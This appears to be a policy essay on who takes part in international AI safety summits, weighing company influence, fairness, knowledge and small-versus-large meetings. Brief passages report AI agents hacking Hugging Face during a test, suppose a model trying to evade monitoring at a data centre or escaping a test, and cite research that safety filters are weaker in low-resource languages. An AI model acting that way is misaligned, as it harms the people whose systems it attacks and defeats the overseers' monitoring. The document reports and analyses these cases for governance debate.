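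The four civil society bodies were LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri. They represented a narrow part of civil society. All four are expert organisations, and most work mainly on AI safety. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation, although such groups had made up much of the coalition behind the 2023 letter.

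### Who set the agendas and influenced the wording?

Company executives had some influence on the first summit before there was a guest list, because the heads of three leading developers had suggested such a meeting to Sunak. This is probably the clearest case in the series of companies helping to set an agenda.

The companies were not alone in wanting governments to discuss catastrophic risk. Nonprofit groups had campaigned on it that spring, and Sunak gave a justification that did not depend on the companies in a speech before the summit. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. He also declined to rush into regulation, arguing that Britain should encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. That position suited the companies,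 but a government keen on economic growth could have reached it without their help.

In Paris the host's economic priorities seem to have mattered more than anything the safety teams of AI companies wanted. According to RUSI, companies' safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city, in sessions that the participating organisations had arranged in a hurry. Meanwhile Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Companies also benefited from that programme, so it is hard to separate the government's interests from theirs. A host that wants investment can favour the same policies as companies that want customers and light regulation, without those companies having captured the government.

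Civil society was not always outnumbered in the preparations. The Paris working group on governance included more civil society organisations than technology companies. Members of such a group have a chance to influence the agenda, but only a record of whose proposals were kept would show who succeeded.

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but still exclude them from agenda-setting and decisions. They attribute part of the problem to the summits' lack of a permanent secretariat, a standard procedure for handling outside contributions, and early notice of who will host next. Groups learn late what a host wants and have to respond at the last minute. Companies face the same uncertainty, but a large firm with government relations staff in several capitals can adapt to a new host much more easily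 than a charity that must raise money for the flights.

The final texts give mixed evidence of companies' influence. In New Delhi the governments recognised voluntary measures led by industry, which would suit a company hoping to avoid regulation. The American government also wanted this, and the declaration needed its support. In Paris the signatories made it a priority to avoid market concentration, which the largest AI companies had no obvious reason to ask for. Kak had spoken on that subject 15 months earlier, but the speech may not have influenced the text, since competition authorities were already looking into the matter.

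Vague wording is weak evidence of industry capture because diplomacy produces it anyway. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, the search for a common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". That explanation fits the Paris and New Delhi summits well, since their texts had to satisfy 57 and 90 states, but it fits the Paris Call less well, since only six states were on its first list.

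The most heavily qualified promise in the Paris Call would also take the most control away from developers. They agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", then "as appropriate", and consistently with existing practices. Company lawyers may have asked for these qualifications, but officials could also have written them unprompted, since the governments at Bletchley used "as appropriate" about their own duties. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. Successive drafts with each party's comments would show who asked for what, but the organisers do not seem to have released any.

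Companies may also influence a text by shaping the vocabulary that everyone brings to it. At New Delhi, the journalist Karen Hao said corporate control over how people talk about AI was one of the summit's biggest risks. "Regulation", for instance, can come to mean voluntary standards, and "sovereignty" can mean a government buying a proprietary system it cannot inspect. Alanoca and Okolo argue that these meanings go unchallenged when civil society is absent. This kind of influence is plausible and would explain how companies could get agreeable wording without drafting it, but it is also the hardest kind to test for.

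### Why governments want companies in the room

Companies hold the models and much of the technical knowledge about them. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and few governments had such a law when the summits began. Sunak complained that only the developers were testing their systems, but this was partly an argument for inviting them, because officials could not start testing without access to the models. By then Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce to build its own expertise.

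Only companies can also make commitments about their own conduct. A minister can promise to regulate a developer but cannot promise that its engineers will stop a training run. For a small country with no frontier developer and a market too small to give it much bargaining power, a voluntary promise may be the only safeguard available for now. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, so they have made no promise under it about outside testing or shutdown, however good its text is.

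Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford, defended the Bletchley summit on practical grounds, saying the alternative was no event at all rather than a better one. A more balanced guest list could have meant no commitments on testing if leading companies had refused to attend a meeting run by their critics, or if governments had seen no point in meeting without the companies.

These are good reasons to invite the companies that build frontier models. They are much weaker reasons to invite dozens of other firms to a meeting with very few places, or to give chief executives, but not academics, a private session with the prime minister. Governments also need more than technical knowledge of a model. A developer can explain how its system performs on a test, but a union is more likely to know what happened to workers whose employer used the system to decide whom to dismiss.

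The need for companies to take part also doesn't explain why anyone else has to leave. Ten companies signed the Paris Call alongside four civil society bodies. But those bodies mostly share the companies' interest in the technical side of safety, and companies might be less willing to sign alongside a union that wanted binding rules on dismissals.

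## Why does it matter who takes part?

Five arguments support bringing more countries and more independent groups into AI summits: fairness, knowledge, effectiveness, stability and independence. The argument from knowledge has the best evidence, and the argument from stability has the least. Several also support measures other than a seat at a summit, such as money for local testing or a right to compensation.

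### The bank example

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself on a user's behalf. Suppose a foreign company runs an agent that breaks into the largest bank on a small island and disables its payment system. Shops can't take cards and employers can't pay wages. Someone has to find out what happened, stop the agent and cover the losses.

At the special summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

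Between May and July 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The UN's Scientific Panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that loss of control needed three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

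Even without AI, a cyberattack can do serious damage to a small economy. In 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. The attack hit hospital and tax systems and caused losses of about 2.4 per cent of GDP, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*.

### Fairness

- People should have a say in decisions that bind them or could seriously harm them.
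- What governments decide at AI summits, or fail to decide, could seriously harm people in countries that are not there.
- Those countries should therefore have a say at the summits.

Democratic theorists call the first premise the *all-affected principle*. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for it and applies it to AI systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place.

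The principle needs limits, because almost every decision affects somebody. An employer's hiring decision matters a great deal to the applicants, but they don't get a vote. One way to narrow the principle is to give a say only to people whom a decision binds, as a law binds citizens. That version would not give the island a say, since the summit texts do not legally bind even the governments that sign them. The argument for including the island therefore has to rest on serious harm.

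Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan pointed out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that AI systems from the leading countries can spread misinformation, bias and safety faults anywhere in the world. Regulation also affects other countries, and Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules push them to conform to standards that may not suit their economies or their capacity for enforcement.

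A summit may not be where the island needs a say. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government could attend every summit and still have no influence over these decisions. But Chesterman notes that states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and companies. A seat at a summit would be worth more to the island if the larger governments there were prepared to use those powers.

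Another objection is that being affected may justify protection but not a seat. Airline passengers have no vote on aircraft design and rely instead on safety certificates and the right to sue. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) includes accessible ways to bring a challenge, impartial review and effective redress among its principles for the legitimate use of AI. The bank's customers would probably care more about getting their money back than about whether their prime minister had spoken at a summit.

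But somebody has to write the rules that protect them. To claim compensation, the customers would need to know which company ran the agent. Chesterman proposes minimal transparency rules so that people can trace what an AI system does back to a person, company or state. The customers would also need a court that could enforce a ruling against that company. A court on the island could order a foreign company to pay, but would struggle to collect if the company had no office or property there. Without an agreement between governments, the bank, its customers and the island's taxpayers could bear most of the loss. An island that takes no part in the talks depends on other governments to ask for such an agreement.

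*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for open consultation or for representation, so the island could share a delegate with other islands. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), the aim of wider participation is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they disagree with the result. The island would have much more reason to accept losing if other governments had heard and answered its case for compensation than if it had only received a finished text to sign.

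The argument also assumes that governments speak for their people, and some do not. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. They report that activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear the use of facial recognition cameras for surveillance. A government that wants to watch its opponents might use its seat to resist limits on surveillance. Several governments that already attend present the same problem, so it would be unfair to hold it against smaller states alone. It is a better reason to admit people from outside government as well.

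### Knowledge

- Some risks appear mainly where people use AI, and not where companies build it.
- People in those places can often recognise the risks sooner than developers can.
- Governments at a summit are more likely to learn about the risks if people from those places take part.
- Wider participation should therefore lead to better decisions.

Language provides the clearest evidence for the first two premises. In November 2026 the Scientific Panel published a brief on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can get around the safety protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources. The panel also found that countries could check how systems perform in their own languages by building tests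 with native speakers. It advised them to do this, with dialects included, before using AI in public services, according to Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*.

Research on African languages supports the finding about performance. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compared models on seven kinds of task in English and 14 African languages. Every model did better in English. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had the best average in African languages, scored 67.0 in them and 81.0 in English. The gap was about 3 points for working out what a user wants, but over 22 points for mathematics. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may since have narrowed.

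Azime and colleagues think a shortage of training data is partly to blame. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but they make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text that developers use to train models.

A model can be bad at mathematics in Hausa without being dangerous in Hausa, so safety needs separate evidence. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they do most of this work in English and a few other widely used languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, found that this training is often less effective in languages with less data. Faruna's *LSR* (2026), a test covering West African languages such as Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, found that a model that appears about 90 per cent safe in English may comply with around half of the harmful requests in these languages.

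Guardrails, the separate filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model, have the same weakness. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) found that every family of guardrails they tested scored highest in English. They concluded that tests centred on English give a misleading picture of safety in other languages. A developer who tests only in English will miss failures that a Yoruba speaker could find quickly.

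Other local risks are political and environmental. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips that worsened ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election. Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's AI strategy covers electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies. Developers may know about such problems in general, but they are less likely to know which rumour could start a riot in a particular town.

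The weakest premise is the one that links this knowledge to summits. None of the language researchers needed a summit invitation to find these failures, and companies and research groups can act on the findings directly. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 60 organisations adopted a five-year goal of providing safe, effective AI services in the languages of an estimated 3.4 billion people, though so far this is only a pledge.

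A seat at a summit could still affect how high the problem ranks on the agenda. India's role as host probably helped bring about the companies' New Delhi pledge on testing across languages, although one summit is weak evidence. The argument also supports inviting the right people more than inviting more governments. A nurse who has to use a chatbot in a local language may know more about how it fails than a minister who works in English.

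The island's most important local knowledge might be about the bank. In its risk assessment, the foreign company could treat the failure of one small bank as a minor loss because it would barely affect the world economy. An official on the island would know that the same bank handles most people's wages, the hospital's purchases and the government's pension payments. Governments that measured catastrophe by worldwide deaths or dollars could overlook an event that stopped a country's economy for a week.

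### Effectiveness

- Dangerous AI capabilities will spread to many countries.
- A safeguard can fail if a state where the capability is available cannot or will not apply it.
- States are more likely to apply safeguards that they helped to design.
- Designing safeguards that work therefore requires wide participation.

AI use has spread quickly. The internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Use is still uneven. From April to June 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South, according to Scientific Panel figures cited by Boechat.

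The ability to build frontier models has spread much less, because only a few economies have the necessary chips, data centres and money. A country can also download capable open models, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. But the World Bank reports that open models have made up a falling share of notable new releases since 2020.

But criminals can cause harm without building a model. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack government agencies in Mexico and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Adan cites AI tools for biological design, some of which need fairly little computing power. If one country failed to stop someone from publishing a tool that helped people build biological weapons, the consequences could be global. The premise about spread is therefore strong for misuse but weaker for risks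 that arise while a company trains a frontier model.

#### States that cannot apply safeguards

Many states lack the staff to respond when something goes wrong. A computer security incident response team collects reports of attacks, works out what caused them and helps the victims recover. The World Bank found that high-income countries host more than 500 of these teams, while only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the leading international association.

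One figure is a number of teams and the other is a number of countries, and a low-income country could have a team that has not joined FIRST. In a briefing before the Barbados summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, shortened the comparison to 500 teams against six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That wording probably exaggerates the gap. The figures also do not describe small islands as such. The World Bank classes Barbados, for example, as a high-income country.

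Gill said that many countries could neither test models from abroad nor prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken concrete steps on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Several had incident response teams, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute. Safeguards are also incomplete in wealthier countries. According to Boechat, 83 per cent of OECD members have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before officials start using a system.

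In the bank example, employees would notice within minutes that payments had stopped, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the cause was an AI agent, a human criminal or a bad software update. The best evidence might be in the foreign company's logs, and the company might not know that its agent had done anything wrong. Incident reports under the Paris Call would help the island only if it had somebody who could interpret them in the middle of the night.

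Stopping the agent is another problem. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company can shut it down. The bank can disconnect its systems, but doing so would prolong the outage. If someone is running an open model on a rented computer, the developer may have no way to stop it.

The "kill switch" Mottley wanted would be a condition of sale, so it would let a government cut off a service its own country had bought. That would work if the bank's own AI assistant caused the damage, but it would not stop an agent that belonged to a customer in another country or one that escaped from a test. Cancelling a subscription would not have helped Hugging Face, which was the victim of somebody else's test. For those cases, the island would need an agreement that the company, or the government where the company is based, would act at the island's request.

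#### States that will not apply safeguards

A seat at a summit would mainly affect a state's willingness to apply safeguards. It does not give the state an incident response team, but willingness can also matter. Chesterman warns that companies may move to countries with more permissive rules. A government that had no part in writing a safeguard might see it as a barrier to its own development and welcome such a company.

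Adan argues that early inclusion builds commitment, and cites two proposed treaties that seem to have faltered because excluding some countries caused mistrust. One was the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, proposed among OECD countries in the 1990s, and the other was the later Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, on intellectual property.

The two cases may be stronger evidence of the danger of shutting out parliaments and the public than of the danger of shutting out poorer states. Negotiations on the investment agreement ended in 1998 after France, one of the negotiating countries, withdrew. The European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in European cities. Excluded countries distrusted both agreements, but the decisive opposition came from within the negotiating group.

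### Stability

- States left out of one forum will form or join another.
- Rival forums will produce conflicting rules, or compete by offering weaker ones.
- Including those states would prevent this.
- Wider participation would therefore make AI governance more stable.

Adan argued in 2023 that if Western governments ignored the countries of the Global South, others would fill the gap, citing China's efforts to build relationships with those countries and its announcement of an AI study group within BRICS.

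Later events only partly fit the argument. Countries have joined several forums at once rather than dividing neatly into camps. Brazil, China and India belong to BRICS, for example, and all three endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Inclusion has not guaranteed agreement either, since the United States took part in the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement.

Summit invitations may also matter less than infrastructure. Segun and colleagues describe Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and cloud projects by Alibaba and by Microsoft. A government choosing which large power to work with will probably think more about affordable computing than about who invited it to a two-day summit.

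It is also unclear whether several forums are worse than one. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, thinks overlapping institutions leave room for experiments and learning. Chesterman finds this too optimistic. Rival forums would be a serious problem if they let companies choose between strict and lax rules, but they could be useful if one tried a testing method that others later copied.

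For the island, the main danger of a split would be poor communication. If it belonged to a group led by China and the company running the agent were American, officials might have no agreed channel for requesting the company's logs, and the American government might hesitate to send sensitive security information. An arrangement covering both groups would help more than membership of either. The island would also gain little from choosing sides, since the World Bank warns that geopolitics could affect countries' access to the AI products they depend on.

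The argument is also stronger for some excluded countries than for others. It gives the United States or Britain much more reason to court a large country that China might otherwise win over than to invite a small island, whose choice of forum would hardly change the balance.

### Independence

- AI companies, and the governments that host them or their summits, have reasons to avoid some subjects.
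- Unions, academics and civil society groups often don't share those reasons.
- They can raise the subjects if they are in the room.
- Summits should therefore include them.

Companies' commercial interests and the way they test their products both support the first premise. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Scientific Panel, in its July 2026 report, noted that the companies building AI still ran many of the safety assessments. The panel also warned that poorer countries might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depended on. A company can test its own model honestly, but outsiders have no way to check that it did, and the company has an obvious reason to publish the favourable results first.

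A host government that is courting AI investment may also prefer not to spend the afternoon on market concentration.

The bank's collapse would give almost every official participant a reason to keep quiet. The company might blame the customer who was using its agent. Its home government might want to protect an important exporter. The island's regulator could be embarrassed that it had supervised the bank poorly, and the bank would want to avoid panicking its depositors.

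Other people could fill in what these accounts left out. The bank workers' union might know that managers had recently cut the night staff who watched for unusual transactions. Academics could check the company's explanation against its logs, if they had access. A consumer group could count how many people had missed a rent payment. The island's government could have reasons to keep quiet about some of this, so giving it a seat would not be enough.

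Independence is a matter of degree. Some academics receive money or computing power from AI companies. Charities depend on donors with their own priorities, and unions speak first for their members, who may want different things from people without jobs. A summit that invited only groups specialising in catastrophic risk would probably hear little about the night staff. The premise is more convincing for a mixture of groups with different funding and interests than for any single organisation.

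Critics also object that nobody elected these groups. That is a good reason not to give them a vote on a declaration that commits governments, but a weaker reason to stop them from speaking. The value of a union's evidence about staff cuts depends on whether it is accurate, and the chief executives at the summits are unelected too. Some groups do have a mandate, such as unions whose members choose their leaders. Others represent only their staff and donors and should not claim to speak for the public.

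How the groups get in also matters. If a host picks them, it can choose the ones least likely to embarrass it, so a long list of organisations is weak evidence of independence.

### Would a summit without the island ask the same questions?

Some of the questions about the bank would probably come up anyway, because large countries also have banks and worry about cyberattacks. The Paris Call covers both detection and shutdown, although few states signed it at first.

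A small state would be more likely than a large one to ask whether a developer must shut a model down at a foreign government's request. Compensation is also missing from the Paris Call's main promises. A larger state has less need for an international rule on compensation, because it can use its own courts and threaten to close its market. Macron told the Barbados summit in a video message that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. France can make that threat because it is part of the EU. If an island of 300,000 people made the same threat, a company might stop selling there.

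A sympathetic delegate from Norway or Canada could raise these points on the island's behalf. But that delegate would have other priorities, and might give up compensation in the final hours to save a clause that mattered more at home.

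## Is there a good case for keeping the meetings small?

There is a good case for keeping some meetings small, especially those where officials compare test results on dangerous models. The case for keeping a whole summit small is weaker, because any small group would have to invite the states most likely to refuse an agreement on frontier AI, and the G7, with only seven countries, dropped safety from its own AI statement in 2025.

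### The argument for fewer countries

Very few organisations can build frontier AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), international rules need to cover 5 to 10 companies. Those companies rely on a supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group control exports of goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If the governments with authority over these few firms agreed on a rule, they could probably enforce it without anyone else's consent.

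This argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. If better methods let someone build a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, many more governments would have a developer to supervise.

Small groups can also move faster. Adan, who favours inclusion, acknowledges that smaller, more similar groups tend to reach consensus sooner and that other countries can adopt their rules later. The EU wrote its data protection law for its own members, and governments elsewhere borrowed from it. The plan for a global minimum tax on companies began within the OECD and the G20, then spread to more than 130 countries. A small island could likewise benefit from an American law that made developers secure their agents, even without helping to write it.

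Secrecy is probably the best reason for a small meeting. Suppose a company finds that its newest model has tried to evade monitoring at a particular data centre. Lucia Velasco, the lead author of the two-track proposal for the summits, said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that it would make no sense to discuss such a finding with every country, and asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a state at the opposite end of AI development. Details of the finding could help a rival copy the model or a criminal repeat a dangerous result, and each extra delegation makes a leak more likely. But organisers could close that one session without shortening the guest list for the whole summit.

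Supporters of small meetings also worry that severe risks get less attention when the agenda is broad. Before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which organises discussions on international governance, told Transformer that the broader agenda could lead to "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Miailhe said a good consultant would advise the organisers to push one or two subjects, not seven. After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a piece for RUSI that combining extreme risks, faster AI development and social harms at one summit would produce weak results on all of them.

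A narrow agenda doesn't require a short guest list, though. A host could invite 190 countries to discuss only biological weapons, or seven countries to discuss everything from jobs to film-making.

Deciding who belongs in the small group is also hard. If organisers choose the most powerful countries, they need both the United States and China, whose rivalry makes agreement difficult. If they choose countries that agree with one another, the group can move faster but will probably leave China out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share advanced chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

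### The arithmetic of consensus

If each party to a negotiation independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking the text, and everyone has to accept it, the chance of agreement is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of parties. That is 57 per cent with 28 parties, the number of states at Bletchley, and 4 per cent with 163, about as many as might come to a well-attended UN meeting.

These figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate the odds in any real negotiation. They also change a great deal with the assumed chance of a block:

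| Chance that each party blocks | 16 parties | 28 parties | 163 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 97% | 95% | 72% |
| 2 per cent | 72% | 57% | 4% |
| 10 per cent | 19% | 5% | Almost zero |

A group of 163 parties is more likely to agree on an easy subject than a group of 28 is on a harder one. Even 16 parties will probably fail to agree on a very divisive subject.

The bigger problem is the assumption that governments decide independently. They consult allies, negotiate in blocs and watch what the most powerful states do. Suppose instead that only three powerful states ever block a text, each with a probability of 15 per cent. The chance of agreement is then 61 per cent whether 163 parties meet, 28 meet or the three meet alone, so leaving out the smaller nations would not make agreement more likely.

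Real agreements also fit the independent model badly. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that all 193 member states supported a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI introduced by the United States. Under the 2 per cent assumption, the chance of that was about 2 per cent. The resolution was broad and non-binding, so few governments had much reason to oppose it.

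A summit host doesn't need unanimity either. A government's refusal to sign can make a summit text less useful, but others can still endorse it, as 57 states did in Paris without the United States or the United Kingdom.

Size probably does have some effect. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* concluded that the Paris summit's larger size made consensus much harder to reach. But that doesn't show that the objections came from the newcomers.

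### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The two best-known refusals to endorse a summit text came from states that had endorsed the main texts at both Bletchley and Seoul. Both states would almost certainly belong to any small group of leading AI countries.

Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the government's reasons for not signing the Paris declaration in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

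The American government's reasons are less certain. The Law Gazette reported that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety and warned, as quoted in Computer Weekly, that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

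Clearer language on global governance might have satisfied Britain, but it would probably have made the statement even less acceptable to the United States. If only those two governments had met, they would have had the same disagreement, although they might have reached a narrow agreement on security.

Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris gives some support to keeping the meetings small. A statement that 57 states could accept was too vague for a government with its own institute for testing frontier models. But Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, and that text does not mention frontier AI, so vagueness was probably not Britain's only reason for refusing in Paris. The British government may also not have wanted to sign without the United States, though Twycross did not say so.

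The United States also signed in New Delhi, where the group was much larger. The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that every G7 country endorsed it. The United States and India signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Kak told AFP that American support for the main declaration showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved".

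The content of the two texts explains the American decisions better than the number of countries does, whether or not Kak was right about the industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the United States to find a narrow focus on security easier to accept. The Paris Call had that focus and began with a small group of states, but the United States did not join. This one case is not conclusive, especially since the American government had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under a different president.

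### Did wider participation dilute safety?

Many safety researchers were angry after Paris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI and economic disruption.

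None of these remarks blamed the number of countries. Daniel Eth, who works on AI governance, came closer in a comment quoted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Eth wrote that the statement sidelined dangers such as loss of control in favour of "vague rhetoric on things like 'inclusivity'". Eth's complaint is about inclusivity as a subject, which a host could include or leave out at a meeting of any size.

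The reaction in New Delhi was similar but less heated. Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect told an event there that the word "safety" was missing from the summit's title and, the group feared, from its agenda (Asianet Newsable, *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation risks*). The heads of the leading AI companies spoke mainly about the opportunities in India, but also gave warnings (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and warned of a global totalitarian regime.

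The timing makes the dilution claim somewhat plausible. Safety went from the main subject at Bletchley to one of many in New Delhi, while the number of countries more than tripled. Transformer pointed out that most developing countries were understandably more concerned about access to AI than about catastrophic risk. A host that wants those countries to attend has a good reason to spend more time on access.

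But the French government had its own reasons to change the subject, which predate the Paris guest list and did not depend on a request from a developing country. Kraus traces them to 2023. In 2022 France proposed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the French company Mistral raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". By the time of the summit, Macron was trying to attract private investment in French AI, and the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

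India had industrial aims as well. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that a main goal was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". He said the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "the worst has not come true".

The G7 provides the best test, because it stayed small. In 2023 its members produced a code of conduct for companies that covered biological threats and models that can replicate themselves. In 2025 the same seven countries issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which Kraus found does not contain the word "safety". New members therefore cannot explain the change. Kraus attributes it mainly to the Trump administration, but also to international competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing commercial success. The British and American governments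 also removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes that year.

A group's size doesn't reliably predict how seriously it treats risks, even within a single summit. In Seoul, the 27 states that backed the ministerial statement described severe risks in more detail than the ten states that backed the leaders' declaration. A supporter of small groups could still reply that a larger group would have done no better in 2025, and that may be true.

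Some people from developing countries were also working to keep safety on the agenda. In New Delhi, Brazil and Japan co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, and Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety with partners from other countries. She thought mainstream discussions of safety had made too little use of expertise from the Global South. Wider participation may have encouraged hosts to add subjects, but the hosts' industrial aims and the change in American policy explain more of the retreat from safety.

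### Combining small and large meetings

Velasco and colleagues propose a detailed two-track plan that would keep discussion of severe risks in a small core group while other countries take part in a wider forum. The core group would set the agenda for its own track, and the host would set the agenda for the wider one. The summit's political declaration would focus on the core track's subject, advanced AI.

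Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 potential members for the core: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The 15 countries on this list all took part in the Bletchley summit, but 13 other participating countries would lose their place in the main discussion, including all three from Africa and both from Latin America.

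The plan would also allow only core members to host. Switzerland, the 2027 host, is not one of them. Velasco and colleagues want the summit to rotate between regions where feasible, which would be difficult because no core member is in Africa or Latin America.

AI companies might only be observers in the core track, but Velasco and colleagues do not recommend an equivalent place for trade unions or civil society. Two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, but Adan is also a co-author, and according to the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

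Under this plan, supporters of small meetings accept that the series needs a wider forum to be legitimate. Supporters of inclusion give up much more, because most countries would not directly help write the text on severe risks. For example, a small island nation could discuss AI in hospitals at the wider forum, but the core group would decide when a developer must shut down a dangerous agent.

#### Published criteria

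Another option is to publish the conditions for membership so that a host can't simply invite friendly countries. Velasco and colleagues think this would give other countries a clear way to join, but they see a risk that a few powerful states would dominate and that governments would struggle to agree on fair criteria.

Whoever writes the criteria largely decides who gets in. A threshold based on computing power would admit very few countries. A test of whether a country is developing regulation or technical institutions might help Kenya, which was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes but is not among the 16. Smaller nations would have a stronger claim if the criteria included exposure to harm, such as how far a country's banks and hospitals depend on foreign AI. Velasco and colleagues don't suggest this criterion, but they leave room for others.

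With published criteria, the host gives up some control over the guest list, and existing members have to admit any country that qualifies, even if the group becomes harder to manage. Countries outside the group accept that they may not qualify for years, but they at least know what they need to do to join.

#### Opt-in agreements

An opt-in agreement lets every country attend a meeting but commits only those that choose to join. The Paris Call works this way, and so did the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that Britain signed in Paris while refusing to sign the main statement. These agreements don't need consensus, because no government can block the others from joining.

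The disadvantage of an opt-in agreement is that the countries and companies that matter most can stay out. Chesterman describes how human rights norms grew partly because governments deliberately began with broad participation and limited obligations. An opt-in agreement on frontier AI could do the reverse and begin with a few states accepting demanding rules. It would then need a way to draw in the leading developers, such as the condition for market access that Macron proposed. Supporters of inclusion would also have to accept that later signatories may join an agreement they had no chance to change.

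#### Technical cooperation outside the summits

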